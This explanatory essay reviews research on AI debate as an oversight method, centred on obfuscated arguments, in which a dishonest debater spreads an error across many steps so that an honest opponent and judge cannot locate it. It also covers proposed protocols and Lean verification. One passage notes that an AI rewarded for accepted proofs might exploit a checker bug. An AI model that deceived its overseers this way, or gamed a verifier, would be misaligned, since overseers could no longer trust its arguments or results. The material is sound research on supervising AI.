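Cross-examination doesn't help here, because the dishonest debater has not been ambiguous. Copies of that debater can all give the same meaning for every claim, and none of them knows where the error is.

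The rule about dependent answers spares the honest debater from guessing, but it lets assumptions accumulate. If the honest debater may take A as given, then A ⇒ F is certainly false, and they can attack it every time. But the next round also takes A as given, although A has an even chance of being false. After ten such rounds, the chance that all ten assumptions are true is again 1 in 1,024, and a debater who is allowed to assume false claims can defend almost anything.

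Barnes and Christiano's recipe for arguments in ordinary language works the same way. The dishonest debater looks for a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50 per cent likely to be true if their answer is wrong. The sub-claim should sound like something an honest debater would say and have enough content to support the answer if everyone assumes it. The debater argues that the sub-claim is true and that it implies their answer, then repeats the process. Eventually they are either defending something true or able to assume so many relevant falsehoods that the wrong answer is easy to defend.

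### Spreading an error thinly

In the example of counting the primes below 2³⁰⁰, the honest debater knew the exact count for every range. Barnes and colleagues also considered debaters who can count exactly only in small intervals. These debaters also happen to know the count for one large interval, but for everything in between they have a rough estimate whose errors average out to zero.

Suppose both debaters know that the large interval contains 1,000 numbers of the kind they are counting, but the dishonest one claims 1,008. The dishonest debater must now claim a count for each half.

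| | First half | Second half | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True count (unknown for the halves) | 499 | 501 | 1,000 |
| Both debaters' estimate | 497 | 501 | 998 |
| Dishonest debater's claim | 502 | 506 | 1,008 |

The estimates add up to 998, so the dishonest debater adds five to each to reach 1,008. Both claims look five too high to the honest debater, who knows that the total is wrong but has no reason to challenge one half instead of the other.

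They choose a half at random, and the dishonest debater divides the excess again. The average excess falls from 8 to 4, 2 and 1, and after ten halvings it is 8/1,024, or less than 0.01. Counts are whole numbers, so if the estimates are fairly accurate, the claim for the last interval will probably be exactly right, and the debaters will find no error when they count it.

According to Barnes and colleagues, an argument that overstates a count by *k* contains about *k* errors, and each random choice discards half of them. After many more than log₂ *k* rounds, the honest debater will probably find none. With eight errors, log₂ *k* is only 3. Unlike the honest debater who sums the numbers from 1 to 8, this one knows the right answer but not the numbers leading up to it.

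### The factors of RSA-2048

RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number published as a challenge to code-breakers. It is the product of two large primes, which nobody has published. Yet efficient tests can show that a number is not prime without finding its factors.

In *Debate update*, two debaters disagree about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater reports that a test shows it is composite, and supports the test with a proof that a lemma is true and that it implies the test identifies composite numbers correctly. The dishonest debater picks a number X such that, as far as either debater can tell, a factor is equally likely to lie above or below it, then claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it.

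At least one of these two claims is false. But if the honest debater always knew which one to attack, they could keep halving the range and find a factor in about a thousand rounds, which would break a code that is supposed to be unbreakable in practice. The 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes how the dishonest debater can also divide the range into many intervals at once and claim that each one contains no factor. At most two of these claims are false, so with a million intervals, a random challenge has at most a two-in-a-million chance of succeeding.

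The honest debater has to say, "I don't know which claim is wrong, but one of them must be, because my argument is sound." The dishonest debater can say the same about the claims in the proof of the test. As the debaters go deeper into either argument, they reach a claim that one side calls correct and the other calls very probably correct.

Barnes and Christiano offered this particular example only as a simple illustration and did not believe it would cause trouble for debate. The two arguments look very different, and the honest debater might persuade the judge that checking the proof is much easier than finding the factors, so that failing to find a mistake in the proof is informative even though failing to find a factor is not. Barnes told Filan that the proof is also fairly short. One reader of the post asked why the judge couldn't verify all of it, and in this case the judge probably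 could.

### Trees of physics claims

The arguments about physics were harder to tell apart. As far as Barnes and Christiano could see, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. They published three of these arguments as trees: one about the icebergs, one about a train on a circular track and one about a ball on a string.

Each tree starts with a question that has an honest and a dishonest answer. The dishonest answers to the sub-questions below it are supposed to imply the dishonest answer above. In one tree, for example, answering "yes" to two sub-questions is supposed to establish that something speeds up. The error could be in a sub-question whose dishonest answer is clearly worse than the honest one, or in a step where the answers don't imply the one above. At every early branch it was unclear which half contained the mistake, and the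 researchers saw no easier way to find it than to look at every claim in the tree.

A reader noticed that the honest debater in the ball example had spread their doubt equally over the parts of the argument. Someone who knew only that the conclusion was false would have given the same probabilities. The honest debater knew the answer from physics, but this knowledge did not help them find the mistake.

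Honest arguments turned out to be long too. The honest trees that Barnes and Christiano wrote out for comparison had about 30 claims with less than half of the tree expanded. The honest tree for the question about three icebergs had more than 20 claims, and only one of its branches had reached a leaf. One of its claims was so badly supported that the honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on it. Repairing the argument would have required restructuring that part around all the forces on the iceberg: gravity, buoyancy in water and buoyancy in air.

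The two sides hardly disagreed at the leaves of the argument, where the largest gap was between about 100 per cent and 96 per cent. Judges therefore often needed to be 99 per cent sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

A logarithmic scoring rule shows why the judge needs to be so sure. Suppose the honest debater gives a claim a 99.9 per cent chance of being true, and the dishonest debater gives it 96 per cent. If the claim is true, the honest debater gains log₂(0.999/0.96), or about 0.06 points. If it is false, they lose log₂(0.04/0.001), or about 5.3 points. A judge who thinks the claim is true with probability *p* should favour the honest debater only if

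0.057 × *p* > 5.32 × (1 − *p*),

which requires *p* to be above 98.9 per cent. A judge who is 95 per cent sure that the honest debater is right about this claim should still prefer the dishonest debater's number.

These small doubts matter because every step has to be right. If each of 30 independent steps has a 96 per cent chance of being right, the whole argument has a 29 per cent chance (0.96³⁰). At 99 per cent per step, the chance is 74 per cent. A dishonest debater who expresses modest doubt about every step therefore rejects the conclusion without making any claim that looks unreasonable.

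### Why the judge cannot tell the two apart

Whether the argument is sound or obfuscated, the judge sees a long, complicated case. One debater says an error is unlikely enough for the judge to trust the argument, while the other says there is probably an error somewhere but cannot find it. The steps the judge checks are all correct if the argument is sound, and almost all correct if it is obfuscated.

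Checking a single step therefore tells the judge almost nothing. Suppose the judge thinks it equally likely that an argument is sound or that exactly one of its 1,024 leaves is false. The judge checks one leaf chosen at random and finds it true. The probability that the argument is sound rises from 50 per cent to

1 / (1 + 1,023/1,024) ≈ 50.02 per cent.

To reach 90 per cent, the team's original target for correct verdicts, the judge would have to check 911 of the 1,024 leaves.

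Barnes and Christiano looked for other signs that might distinguish honest arguments from obfuscated ones. Someone who makes an obfuscated argument doesn't believe its conclusion, so the argument can't be their reason for believing it. But an honest argument may not reflect its author's real reasons either. An expert often reaches an answer through intuition and shortcuts, then has to justify them or do without them when explaining the answer to a layperson. Honest arguments can also be long and depend on many steps, so those features don't distinguish them from obfuscated ones.

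The judge might still reason that if the argument contained an error, a competent opponent would have found it. This reasoning works for the proof about RSA-2048, but Barnes and Christiano list three ways it can fail. A competent opponent might miss the error. Even if the opponent would have found it, the honest debater may not know that. Or the honest debater may know it from seeing many similar arguments, but have no way to demonstrate it to the judge.

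### What this does to the theory

The PSPACE and NEXP results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that real AI systems would at least have compact ways of thinking about problems that are enormous in human terms, and that debate would let them spell out only the parts a judge needed to see. In *Debate update* they called this hope "overly optimistic".

If the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of work, they wrote, a judge can trust only conclusions in MA. The letters stand for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin can work out anything but may send Arthur only one message. Arthur has a polynomial amount of time to check it and may toss coins to decide what to check. A question is in MA if it meets two conditions:

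- When the answer is yes, Merlin can send a proof of polynomial length that Arthur accepts with a probability of at least 2/3.
- When the answer is no, Arthur accepts any message with a probability of at most 1/3.

Arthur can repeat the check with new coin tosses to make a mistake as unlikely as he wants.

The fall to MA happens because a limited debater can search only so large an argument. An honest debater with no clue to an error's location can be sure of finding it only if the argument is short enough to read from beginning to end. Someone could write out an argument that short in full, as a proof of the kind Merlin sends. Debate may still save the judge most of the reading, but the judge can no longer use it to trust arguments too long for anyone to write down.

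Barnes and Christiano thought that an expert who is justified in being 90 per cent confident of a claim usually could not, in a reasonable time, write an argument that gives a layperson the same confidence. The expert uses concepts that the layperson lacks, and trusts them partly because they have worked before. Without those concepts, the argument becomes much longer, and the expert may no longer be able to see where it goes wrong.

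*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the loss precise for a debate with two levels. Suppose, for example, that an AI system solves a problem in 1,000 steps, and that a person could follow each step only if it were broken into 1,000 smaller ones. A complete explanation would have a million small steps. In the debate, one debater writes out the 1,000 large steps, the other disputes one, and the first expands only that one, so they write 2,000 steps in all. But if one large step is false and neither debater knows which, the opponent has to check all 1,000 in detail, which takes a million small steps, so recursion saves no work.

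The problem also affects iterated amplification, an earlier proposal by Christiano in which a model learns to imitate a person who can pass sub-questions to copies of the model. The person may break a question into sub-questions that the model cannot answer, and this breakdown can look just like a good one unless somebody expands the whole tree.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer could argue that a system trained by debate is safe. It names obfuscated arguments as the main way debate could fail to reach the verdict that a fully expanded argument would give. Expanding an obfuscated argument in full would expose the error, but the debaters don't have the computing power to do it.

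### Arguing that an argument is suspicious

One reader proposed letting the honest debater change the subject of the debate to whether the opponent's argument was the kind in which an error is impossible to find. The researchers agreed that this was the obvious next step, but doubted that honest debaters could justify their suspicions to a judge.

Barnes gave Filan an example of such a suspicion. A complicated argument about forces in a mechanics problem may strike her as odd, because arguments from the conservation of energy are usually simpler. She learned this by solving problems and has no logical argument for it. She doesn't know quantum physics, so she would have no idea which arguments there should look odd, and a judge is in that position on every question.

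To defend her preference in a debate, she would have to claim that the energy approach had worked better on past problems. Following the usual method, she would state how well it worked on the first half of those problems and on the second half, and invite her opponent to challenge either figure. But neither people nor AI systems remember how a rule of thumb performed on every example they learned from, so the debaters would again be arguing over a long record in which neither could find the error.

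Barnes concluded that debate was "significantly less powerful than we were hoping" and that, for knowledge of this kind, it needed to be combined with another method. She and Christiano turned to ways of checking what a model has learned from its training data, instead of making it argue for each conclusion.

### Writing everything out first

Another reader suggested that each debater first write a complete argument that the judge could understand, then read the opponent's. During the debate, they could quote short passages to show a contradiction or a missing justification.

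The researchers answered that this method works and is close to how they expected people to run debates in practice. But the debaters have to write out every step, which limits how long the derivation can be, so the method covers only what a judge could already trust under MA. *Debate update* adds that if writing out every step is feasible, a debate may not be necessary. Both sides could write out their proofs, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could check each step.

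This limit is more serious for some arguments than for others. Nobody could list all the possible factors of RSA-2048, but the honest physics trees had about 30 claims when less than half complete, so a finished one might have 60 or 100. Several people could check that many claims in a day, although each would need to be very sure of their verdicts. The physics trees therefore show that skilled debaters could not tell which branch to follow, but not that nobody could have found the errors. Drawing that stronger conclusion about real subjects requires assuming, as Barnes and Christiano did, that arguments about harder questions are much longer.

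They also noted that a long argument can be trusted without anyone reading all of it if it is robust, meaning that only many errors could overturn it. If a false conclusion required at least a tenth of the leaves to be false, checking 22 leaves at random would find an error in such an argument at least 90 per cent of the time, however large the tree was. In the argument built from A, B and C, by contrast, one false leaf in 1,024 is enough to make the conclusion false. Later protocols try to make debaters use robust arguments.

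### How often the problem occurs

The team did not measure how often experts fail to find the error in a long derivation. When a reader asked whether the team had shown the trees to other experts to see if they could find the flaws, the answer was "Not systematically". Barnes told Filan that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that people can construct such arguments reliably. They had written several, looked them over and judged that someone could become good at it with practice. She was pessimistic herself, but did not think others should necessarily be convinced. *Debate update* gives neither the number of debates the honest side lost this way nor the rate at which a second expert failed to find the error.

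Some later papers state the finding more firmly. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) write that obfuscation "emerged naturally in prior empirical work", citing *Debate update*. They take this to suggest that debaters will tend towards obfuscation in some settings. The Bernoulli debate arose unplanned, but one person was playing both sides, and the published trees were deliberate attempts to build obfuscated arguments.

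The team also found obfuscated arguments in free-text debates, where their importance was even less clear. A dishonest debater who can evade questions and change the subject has little need for a carefully constructed argument. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), a later study with human debaters, did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem. Its debaters wrote free text and supported their claims with quotations, and the judges could take part. A quotation can often settle a dispute about what a text says, so these debates may not have needed long chains of reasoning. The study left open whether obfuscated arguments would become a problem with harder questions.

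One of the researchers suggested in the comments on *Debate update* that language models might be able to construct derivations whose errors nobody can find, even if this does not come naturally to people. If so, experiments with human debaters would make the problem look rarer than it will be with AI debaters.

A commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* saw some reason for optimism, because an obfuscated argument has to spread a small chance of error over a great many steps, and this may often be difficult. It is easy with prime factors, but debaters may be able to recognise the subjects in which it is possible. The commenter proposed trying to construct an obfuscated argument against a correct primality test to see what makes it difficult.

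The reply was that weak forms of the problem are probably common. A debater asked for the best example of something can offer the best one found so far, knowing that more work might turn up a better one. An opponent with more time can usually find a better one, so one remedy is to give each side extra computing power in turn and see whether the verdict changes. This fails for factoring RSA-2048, where a debater who searches a little longer still has nothing to show until they find a factor.

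## What to do when the faulty step cannot be found

If a debater can write out the whole derivation, the error can be found without guessing. A computer can check every step, or an opponent can read them all and show the judge one. Both methods take little of the judge's time but a lot of the writer's. If the derivation is too long to write out, the debaters can only sample it, and the judge may have to decide hundreds of debates instead of one.

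### Checking every step by machine

A formal proof is one that somebody has checked all the way down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People could in theory do this by hand, as Thomas Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, but there are so many steps that they use software instead. They have formalised the four-colour theorem, the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres and Fermat's Last Theorem, among others. If a step doesn't follow, the software rejects it, and the writer learns which step it was.

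The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case of this difficulty. The hypothesis states that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from those at the negative even numbers. These zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in 17 million lines of Lean, made with the company's AI system, Claude. He released no version for people to read because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

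The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) The communities applied four tests that Kevin Buzzard had published eight days earlier in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena:

- Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis? Experts in Lean and number theory had examined it carefully.
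- Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it, and all got the same exported proof.
- Does the code prove that statement? Volunteers put the statement in a file of its own, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to it.
- Is the proof valid? Several independent checkers accepted it. Two of them come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

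The last test matters because Lean has had at least one bug that could let it accept a false proof, and an AI system rewarded for accepted proofs might exploit such a bug. The checkers therefore ran on an exported list of inferences, where any malicious code in the original files could not affect them.

No program can settle the first question, because only people know what they meant. An author who overlooks a small detail may prove something easier than they intended. For example, a function in Lean must return a value for every input, so Mathlib sets 1/0 equal to 0. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Mathlib has to give it one, so the formal statement of the hypothesis excludes that point. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described this statement 16 months before the proof, so nobody wrote it to suit Alpöge's argument.

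Other formal proofs need more care. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard looked at 290 theorems that came with code and found that for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem (quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer, 2026). One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader told only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that Lean had checked the conjecture.

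Machine checking also narrows a dispute, but to the statement being proved rather than a step in the proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, people now have to judge only a few lines and the definitions those lines use, instead of 17 million lines.

Outside mathematics, the hardest part of formalizing an argument may be stating the problem correctly. A formal model of the mistaken iceberg argument, for example, would ignore the surrounding air. In that model the water level falls when the ice melts, and Lean would accept a valid proof of this wrong answer. The debaters would then have to argue about the model.

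The other drawback is the work that formalising takes. Alpöge spent months guiding Claude, according to coverage that Torres summarises. Torres also points out that the checks establish the result without explaining why it holds.

### Letting an opponent read every step

Most arguments have no formal version, so people have to judge their steps. Doubly-efficient debate, the protocol in which one debater writes everything out and the other names one mistake, keeps the number of human judgements small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for a derivation of *T* steps, the debaters' work grows roughly in proportion to *T* log *T*, while the number of questions for the judge does not grow at all. (This is the result for judgements that always come out the same way.)

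The paper's example of the version for uncertain judgements is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The first debater has to find the relevant studies, drop any with clear flaws in their methods, keep only randomised trials that measured exam results after at least six weeks, and then run the statistics, recording a reason for each decision. Suppose it drops one study and predicts that three-quarters of human raters would see a clear flaw. If the opponent objects, raters look only at that study. The first debater wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

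The opponent has to examine every decision and predict what people would say at each one. Those predictions come from what the model already knows, so they take no human time. An obfuscated argument gives the dishonest debater no advantage here, because the opponent reads every step and doesn't have to choose a branch.

Some informal evidence suggests that critics can cope with long written proofs. On the day Alpöge's proof appeared, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, without a machine check. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

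Doubly-efficient debate has two limits that matter for derivations. The first concerns uncertain judgements. If a small change in how people answer each question can change the probability of the final result by up to *K* times as much, the number of answers the judge must collect grows with *K*². For example, if a conclusion depends on 1,000 judgements all being right, and each becomes 0.01 per cent less likely to be right, the chance that they all are falls by about 9.5 percentage points, nearly 1,000 times as much. *K*² is then close to a million, far more than the 1,000 steps in the argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues found that the protocol saves the judge work only if *K* is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps, which here is about 32.

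The second limit is length, because the debaters cannot use recursion to avoid writing out most of the argument.

### Putting probabilities on sub-claims

In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed a protocol for arguments too long to write out. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims. The other, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. The prover then has to find a sub-claim whose probability the estimator got wrong, and say whether the estimate is too high or too low. This means an honest estimator doesn't have to find the error.

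The version that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in July 2026 works like this:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for each combination of true and false sub-claims. A rule agreed in advance turns these into a new probability for the claim. If it differs from the earlier one in the direction the prover named, the prover gains the difference on average. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses it.
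4. The prover picks one sub-claim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 with it.
5. In the last round the judge decides whether the remaining claim is true, and the prover gains or loses according to how far off the estimator was.

The stakes rise by a fixed factor, ρ, each round, so a prover who has told the truth throughout can recover all earlier losses once the estimator makes a mistake.

The false claim F, which a dishonest debater supported with A and "A implies F", shows how this deals with obfuscation. Exactly one of the supporting claims is false, but neither debater knows which. The estimator gives F no chance of being true, with a 50 per cent chance that only A is false and a 50 per cent chance that only "A implies F" is false. The argument fails in both cases, so these estimates are consistent. The prover must then say whether 50 per cent is too high or too low for A, and can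 only guess.

The prover does no better by continuing. After ten levels there are 1,024 leaves and one is false, so the estimator gives each leaf a 1,023/1,024 chance of being true. Suppose the prover picks one and says that this is too low. The judge will probably find that the leaf is true, which earns the prover 1/1,024 of a point. But if it is the false one, the prover loses 1,023/1,024 of a point. The average gain is

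(1,023/1,024) × (1/1,024) − (1/1,024) × (1,023/1,024) = 0.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees, completeness and soundness, for a debate with *d* levels. Completeness guarantees that an honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) on average, whatever the estimator does, if the prover can answer every sub-claim correctly and has a stable decomposition. Soundness protects the judge from a dishonest prover. For any strategy the prover adopts, the estimator has one that limits the prover's average payoff to about 1/ρ^(*d*+1) multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. Lying therefore reduces the payoff, even if the argument is unstable and nobody can find the error. People training the models can also use the payoff to tell whether training has worked.

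The exact definition of stability is that if no sub-claim's probability is wrong by more than ε, then

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρ × ε.

An honest prover needs this because a dishonest estimator can hide a large error by dividing it among many steps. Suppose the prover has a correct proof with 100 steps. The estimator claims that the conclusion is certainly false and that exactly one step is wrong, with every step equally likely to be the wrong one. Each step then has a 99 per cent chance of being right. The estimate is off by 100 percentage points for the conclusion but by only one point for each step.

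If ρ is 4 and the debate has one level, the prover can gain only 0.01 points from this lie. An honest estimator would have lost 1/4², or 0.0625 points, so the estimator does better by lying. Raising ρ to 100 removes this incentive, because an honest estimator then loses only 0.0001 points. But the rewards become so small that they are hard to learn from. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, training needs about ρ^*d* debates to produce a useful signal. With three levels and ρ at 100, that is about a million debates, the same as the number of leaves in the tree.

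The number of sub-claims in each split, *q*, also has to be small, because the bound on the estimator's work contains the factor 2^(3*q*). This factor is 512 for three sub-claims and more than a billion for ten.

### The correction to the theorem

The main theorem in the first version of the paper was wrong because of how the paper defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and are now among the paper's authors. The original definition limited the errors in conditional probabilities, which are the probabilities of sub-claims given that others are true. The corrected definition limits the errors in marginal probabilities, which are the probabilities of sub-claims considered by themselves. In the example above, "A implies F" has a marginal probability of 50 per cent, but its conditional probability given A is zero.

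The earlier rules are still in circulation. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) gives a short account of the protocol in which the estimator can condition each probability on the sub-claims before it. Most public discussion of the protocol took place in the comments on that post, before the correction.

### Whether it solves the original problem

Barnes was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should be "a substantial update" about obfuscated arguments. It had always been possible to avoid being fooled by rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was to avoid being fooled without also rejecting honest arguments that look the same. She thought stability excluded any argument in which errors can build up, including proofs that need every step to be right.

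The proof behind the RSA-2048 test, for example, needs all its lemmas, so a dishonest estimator can reject it by doubting each one a little. Barnes wrote that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in *Debate update*.

The July 2026 definition does not strictly exclude such proofs. A proof with 100 necessary steps is stable if ρ is 100, but then the debates take as much work as checking everything, so her objection still holds in practice. She also called the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading. The July version keeps the title, though its abstract says only that the protocol mitigates the problem.

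Irving agreed. He thought later experiments on debate had been too small to detect obfuscated arguments, and he hoped for more studies with people and for datasets built to expose the problem. Another researcher, Jacob Pfau, gave the result more credit. He suspected that most people who worried about obfuscation had not realised that it need threaten only completeness, so the soundness guarantee would be new to them.

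Pfau also asked whether Barnes's concern was that the soundness result is too weak to be useful in practice. The proof does leave a gap there, because it shows that a good estimator of modest size exists but not that training will find it. The proof constructs the estimator by repeatedly finding a way for the prover to tell the estimates from the truth, then correcting the estimates. Each correction requires the true answers, which nobody has, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that their algorithm "cannot be run".

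An honest prover can sometimes make an argument stable by adding independent evidence. If three independent checks are each wrong 10 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong only 2.8 per cent of the time. Brown-Cohen and Irving report a proof that a stable argument is always possible with enough independent evidence. The proof is based on John von Neumann's error-correcting method. Barnes accepted that the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better by using more independent lines of evidence.

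The judge has to know that the evidence is independent, though. If all three checks rely on the same faulty measurement, the majority is no more reliable than a single check. Some questions may also have no independent evidence. Pfau gives the example of a debate over whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, when the debaters can see the textbook's proof but the judge can't. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, and it is unclear what independent evidence would settle the question.

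The soundness guarantee also depends on the estimator knowing about as much as the prover. A commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving answered that the two are meant to be the same model or similar ones, and that a stronger prover could make arguments its opponent can't defend against.

### A test with small models

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained language models to play the prover and the estimator. The models debated multiple-choice questions from the QuALITY dataset, which are about passages often several thousand words long, rather than derivations. Both debaters started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, though the paper also tried models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 stood in for the human judge.

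Guan and Hou updated the estimator every training round and the prover every fifth round. This fits the theory, in which the prover settles on a strategy and the estimator responds to it. But they trained the estimator only to give accurate probabilities, not to beat the prover.

Neither model learned reliably. The estimator's accuracy hovered around 60 per cent. In the printed debate, its probabilities stayed near 50 per cent at every level, even though it was given the passage. The prover barely changed from its starting model, and its average reward stayed negative or close to zero. It also had trouble with its first task in the protocol, because its sub-claims were often only loosely related to the claim they were supposed to support.

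Guan and Hou blame the failures on a mismatch between what the game rewards and what models can learn from those rewards, and call them structural rather than a matter of scale. That is hard to accept because the limitations they list include small models, shallow debates and limited computing power. Training with the largest model took four days for 120 rounds. They also never tested the estimator on an argument with a deliberately hidden flaw. A prover that can't split a reading question into relevant parts fails before it can produce an obfuscated argument. The experiment is evidence that small models do not learn the game easily, and Guan and Hou say it does not refute the theory.

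### Picking sub-claims at random

Three of the people who worked on the corrected theorem also worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The prover splits a claim into sub-claims and says which are true. The opponent then calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers. If it is too sensitive, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise, the opponent picks a sub-claim at random, and the debate moves on to that one. After a fixed number of levels, a person judges whether the remaining claim is true.

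Suppose a claim about social science counts as true if most of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it. The prover says 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so the prover is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. An opponent who knows nothing about the papers can therefore pick one of the 66 at random and have at least a 1/4 chance of picking one the prover is wrong about.

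If the prover says that only 50 papers support the claim, one false answer is enough to change the result. An opponent who checks one at random might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it, and has to check all 50 to be certain.

| Papers the prover counts | False answers needed to change the result | Chance that one pick finds a false answer | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
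| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

The last column is the fractional block sensitivity, a measure from the theory of how many questions an algorithm needs to ask. To calculate it, give each sub-claim *i* a weight *tᵢ* of zero or more. Whenever reversing a set of answers would change the conclusion, the weights in that set must add up to at least 1. The sensitivity is the smallest total weight that satisfies this condition:

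ρ = minimum of *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t_q*.

With 66 papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, and the total is 66/17, or about 3.9.

The opponent also uses the weights to choose a sub-claim, picking sub-claim *i* with probability *tᵢ*/ρ. If the prover's conclusion is false, correcting all the false answers would change it, so the weights of those answers add up to at least 1. The opponent therefore picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that this definition of ρ is equivalent to the one used in prover-estimator debate.

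If a derivation has 99 steps and needs all of them, reversing the answer about any one step changes the conclusion. Each step must therefore have a weight of at least 1, and the sensitivity is 99. No argument with 99 sub-claims can have a higher sensitivity, because giving every sub-claim a weight of 1 always meets the condition.

If someone who claims that the derivation is faulty can name the faulty step, the opponent only has to check that step, so the sensitivity is 1. The protocol takes a lot of work when nobody knows which step to name.

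### Three levels deep

The gap between the number of leaves in the tree and the number the judge must check grows with each level of the debate. Suppose that a debate has three levels, that each claim rests on 99 sub-claims, and that the prover claims a two-thirds majority every time. The full tree has 99³ = 970,299 leaves. The opponent has at least a 1/4 chance of following a false answer at each level, so a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of ending at a false leaf. After 147 debates, the chance of having caught a dishonest prover at least once is over 90 per cent, and the judge has looked at no more than 147 leaves.

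If each claim instead needs all 99 sub-claims, the guaranteed chance of finding the faulty step in a single debate is only 1 in 970,299. Picking at random is then no better than checking the whole tree.

An honest prover who knows every answer and has an argument of low enough sensitivity never loses, so one loss is enough to expose a false answer. This holds only if the judge never makes a mistake, as the proof assumes. If the judge wrongly rejects one true leaf in 100, an honest prover would lose at least one of 147 debates about 77 per cent of the time.

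The new protocol covers the same problems as prover-estimator debate but has stronger guarantees, which hold for each question rather than on average over many questions. Both sides do best by following the rules honestly, whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's best strategy depends on what the prover does, possibly in complicated ways. Li and colleagues expect this difference to make training more stable, but the paper contains no experiments.

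### What this means for proofs

Li and colleagues also prove that other protocols cannot do much better. They treat human judgement as a black box, which means that the only way to learn what a person would decide about a leaf is to ask. They then suppose that all the leaves are different questions and that every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ. To reach the right verdict with a probability of at least 1 − ε, whether the claim is true or false, a checker has to ask at least

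(1 − 2ε) × ρ^*d*

questions. For three levels of 99 necessary sub-claims and a 90 per cent chance of being right, that is at least 776,240 questions. The checker may see the whole tree in advance, choose each question in light of earlier answers and talk to the prover as much as it likes. None of this reduces the number.

This limit counts the opponent's checks together with the judge's, so it also holds for doubly-efficient debate, where the judge may examine only one step but the opponent reads everything. Li and colleagues note that the protocol could reduce the human judgements on such a tree to one, though the debaters' work would still grow with the number of leaves.

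When nobody has any clue where the error in an ordinary-language proof might be, even a cleverer set of rules cannot replace reading nearly all of the proof. Lean makes each step easy to check but doesn't reduce the number of steps.

A checker can test a formal proof without finding the faulty step because the rules of logic can be written as a program. The PCP theorem shows how to rewrite such a proof so that a checker learns something useful about whether it is correct by reading only three bits chosen at random. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the theorem fails when the checking involves a black box, meaning a process whose answers can be seen but whose workings cannot. The theorem therefore doesn't help with steps that only a person can judge.

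Debaters may also have clues, since mathematicians can often tell quickly that a lemma is false without checking its proof line by line. Barnes thinks this separates the proof of the primality test from the search for factors, because the debaters understand the mathematics behind the test well enough to know which lemma is wrong, if one is. She hopes for a protocol that lets the judge distinguish these two situations, but neither prover-estimator debate nor random sampling does.

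Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters prove mathematical sub-claims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. The physics arguments from 2019 fit neither category well. Like proofs, they depend on nearly every step, but they use words such as "displacement" that the debaters had not defined precisely enough for a machine to check.

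## Tests on mathematics with AI debaters and AI judges

By 2026, several groups had tested debates on mathematics in which language models played every role. In these tests, a solver writes out a whole solution, a critic comments on it, and a third model, usually a weaker one, judges whether the solution is correct. Doubly-efficient debate has the same outline, except that the critic must name one mistake and the judge rules only on that mistake. In the tests, the critic may name a faulty step but doesn't have to, and no further round breaks that step down. The tests measure how much a critic helps a judge who can read the whole derivation, so they provide only indirect evidence about narrowing.

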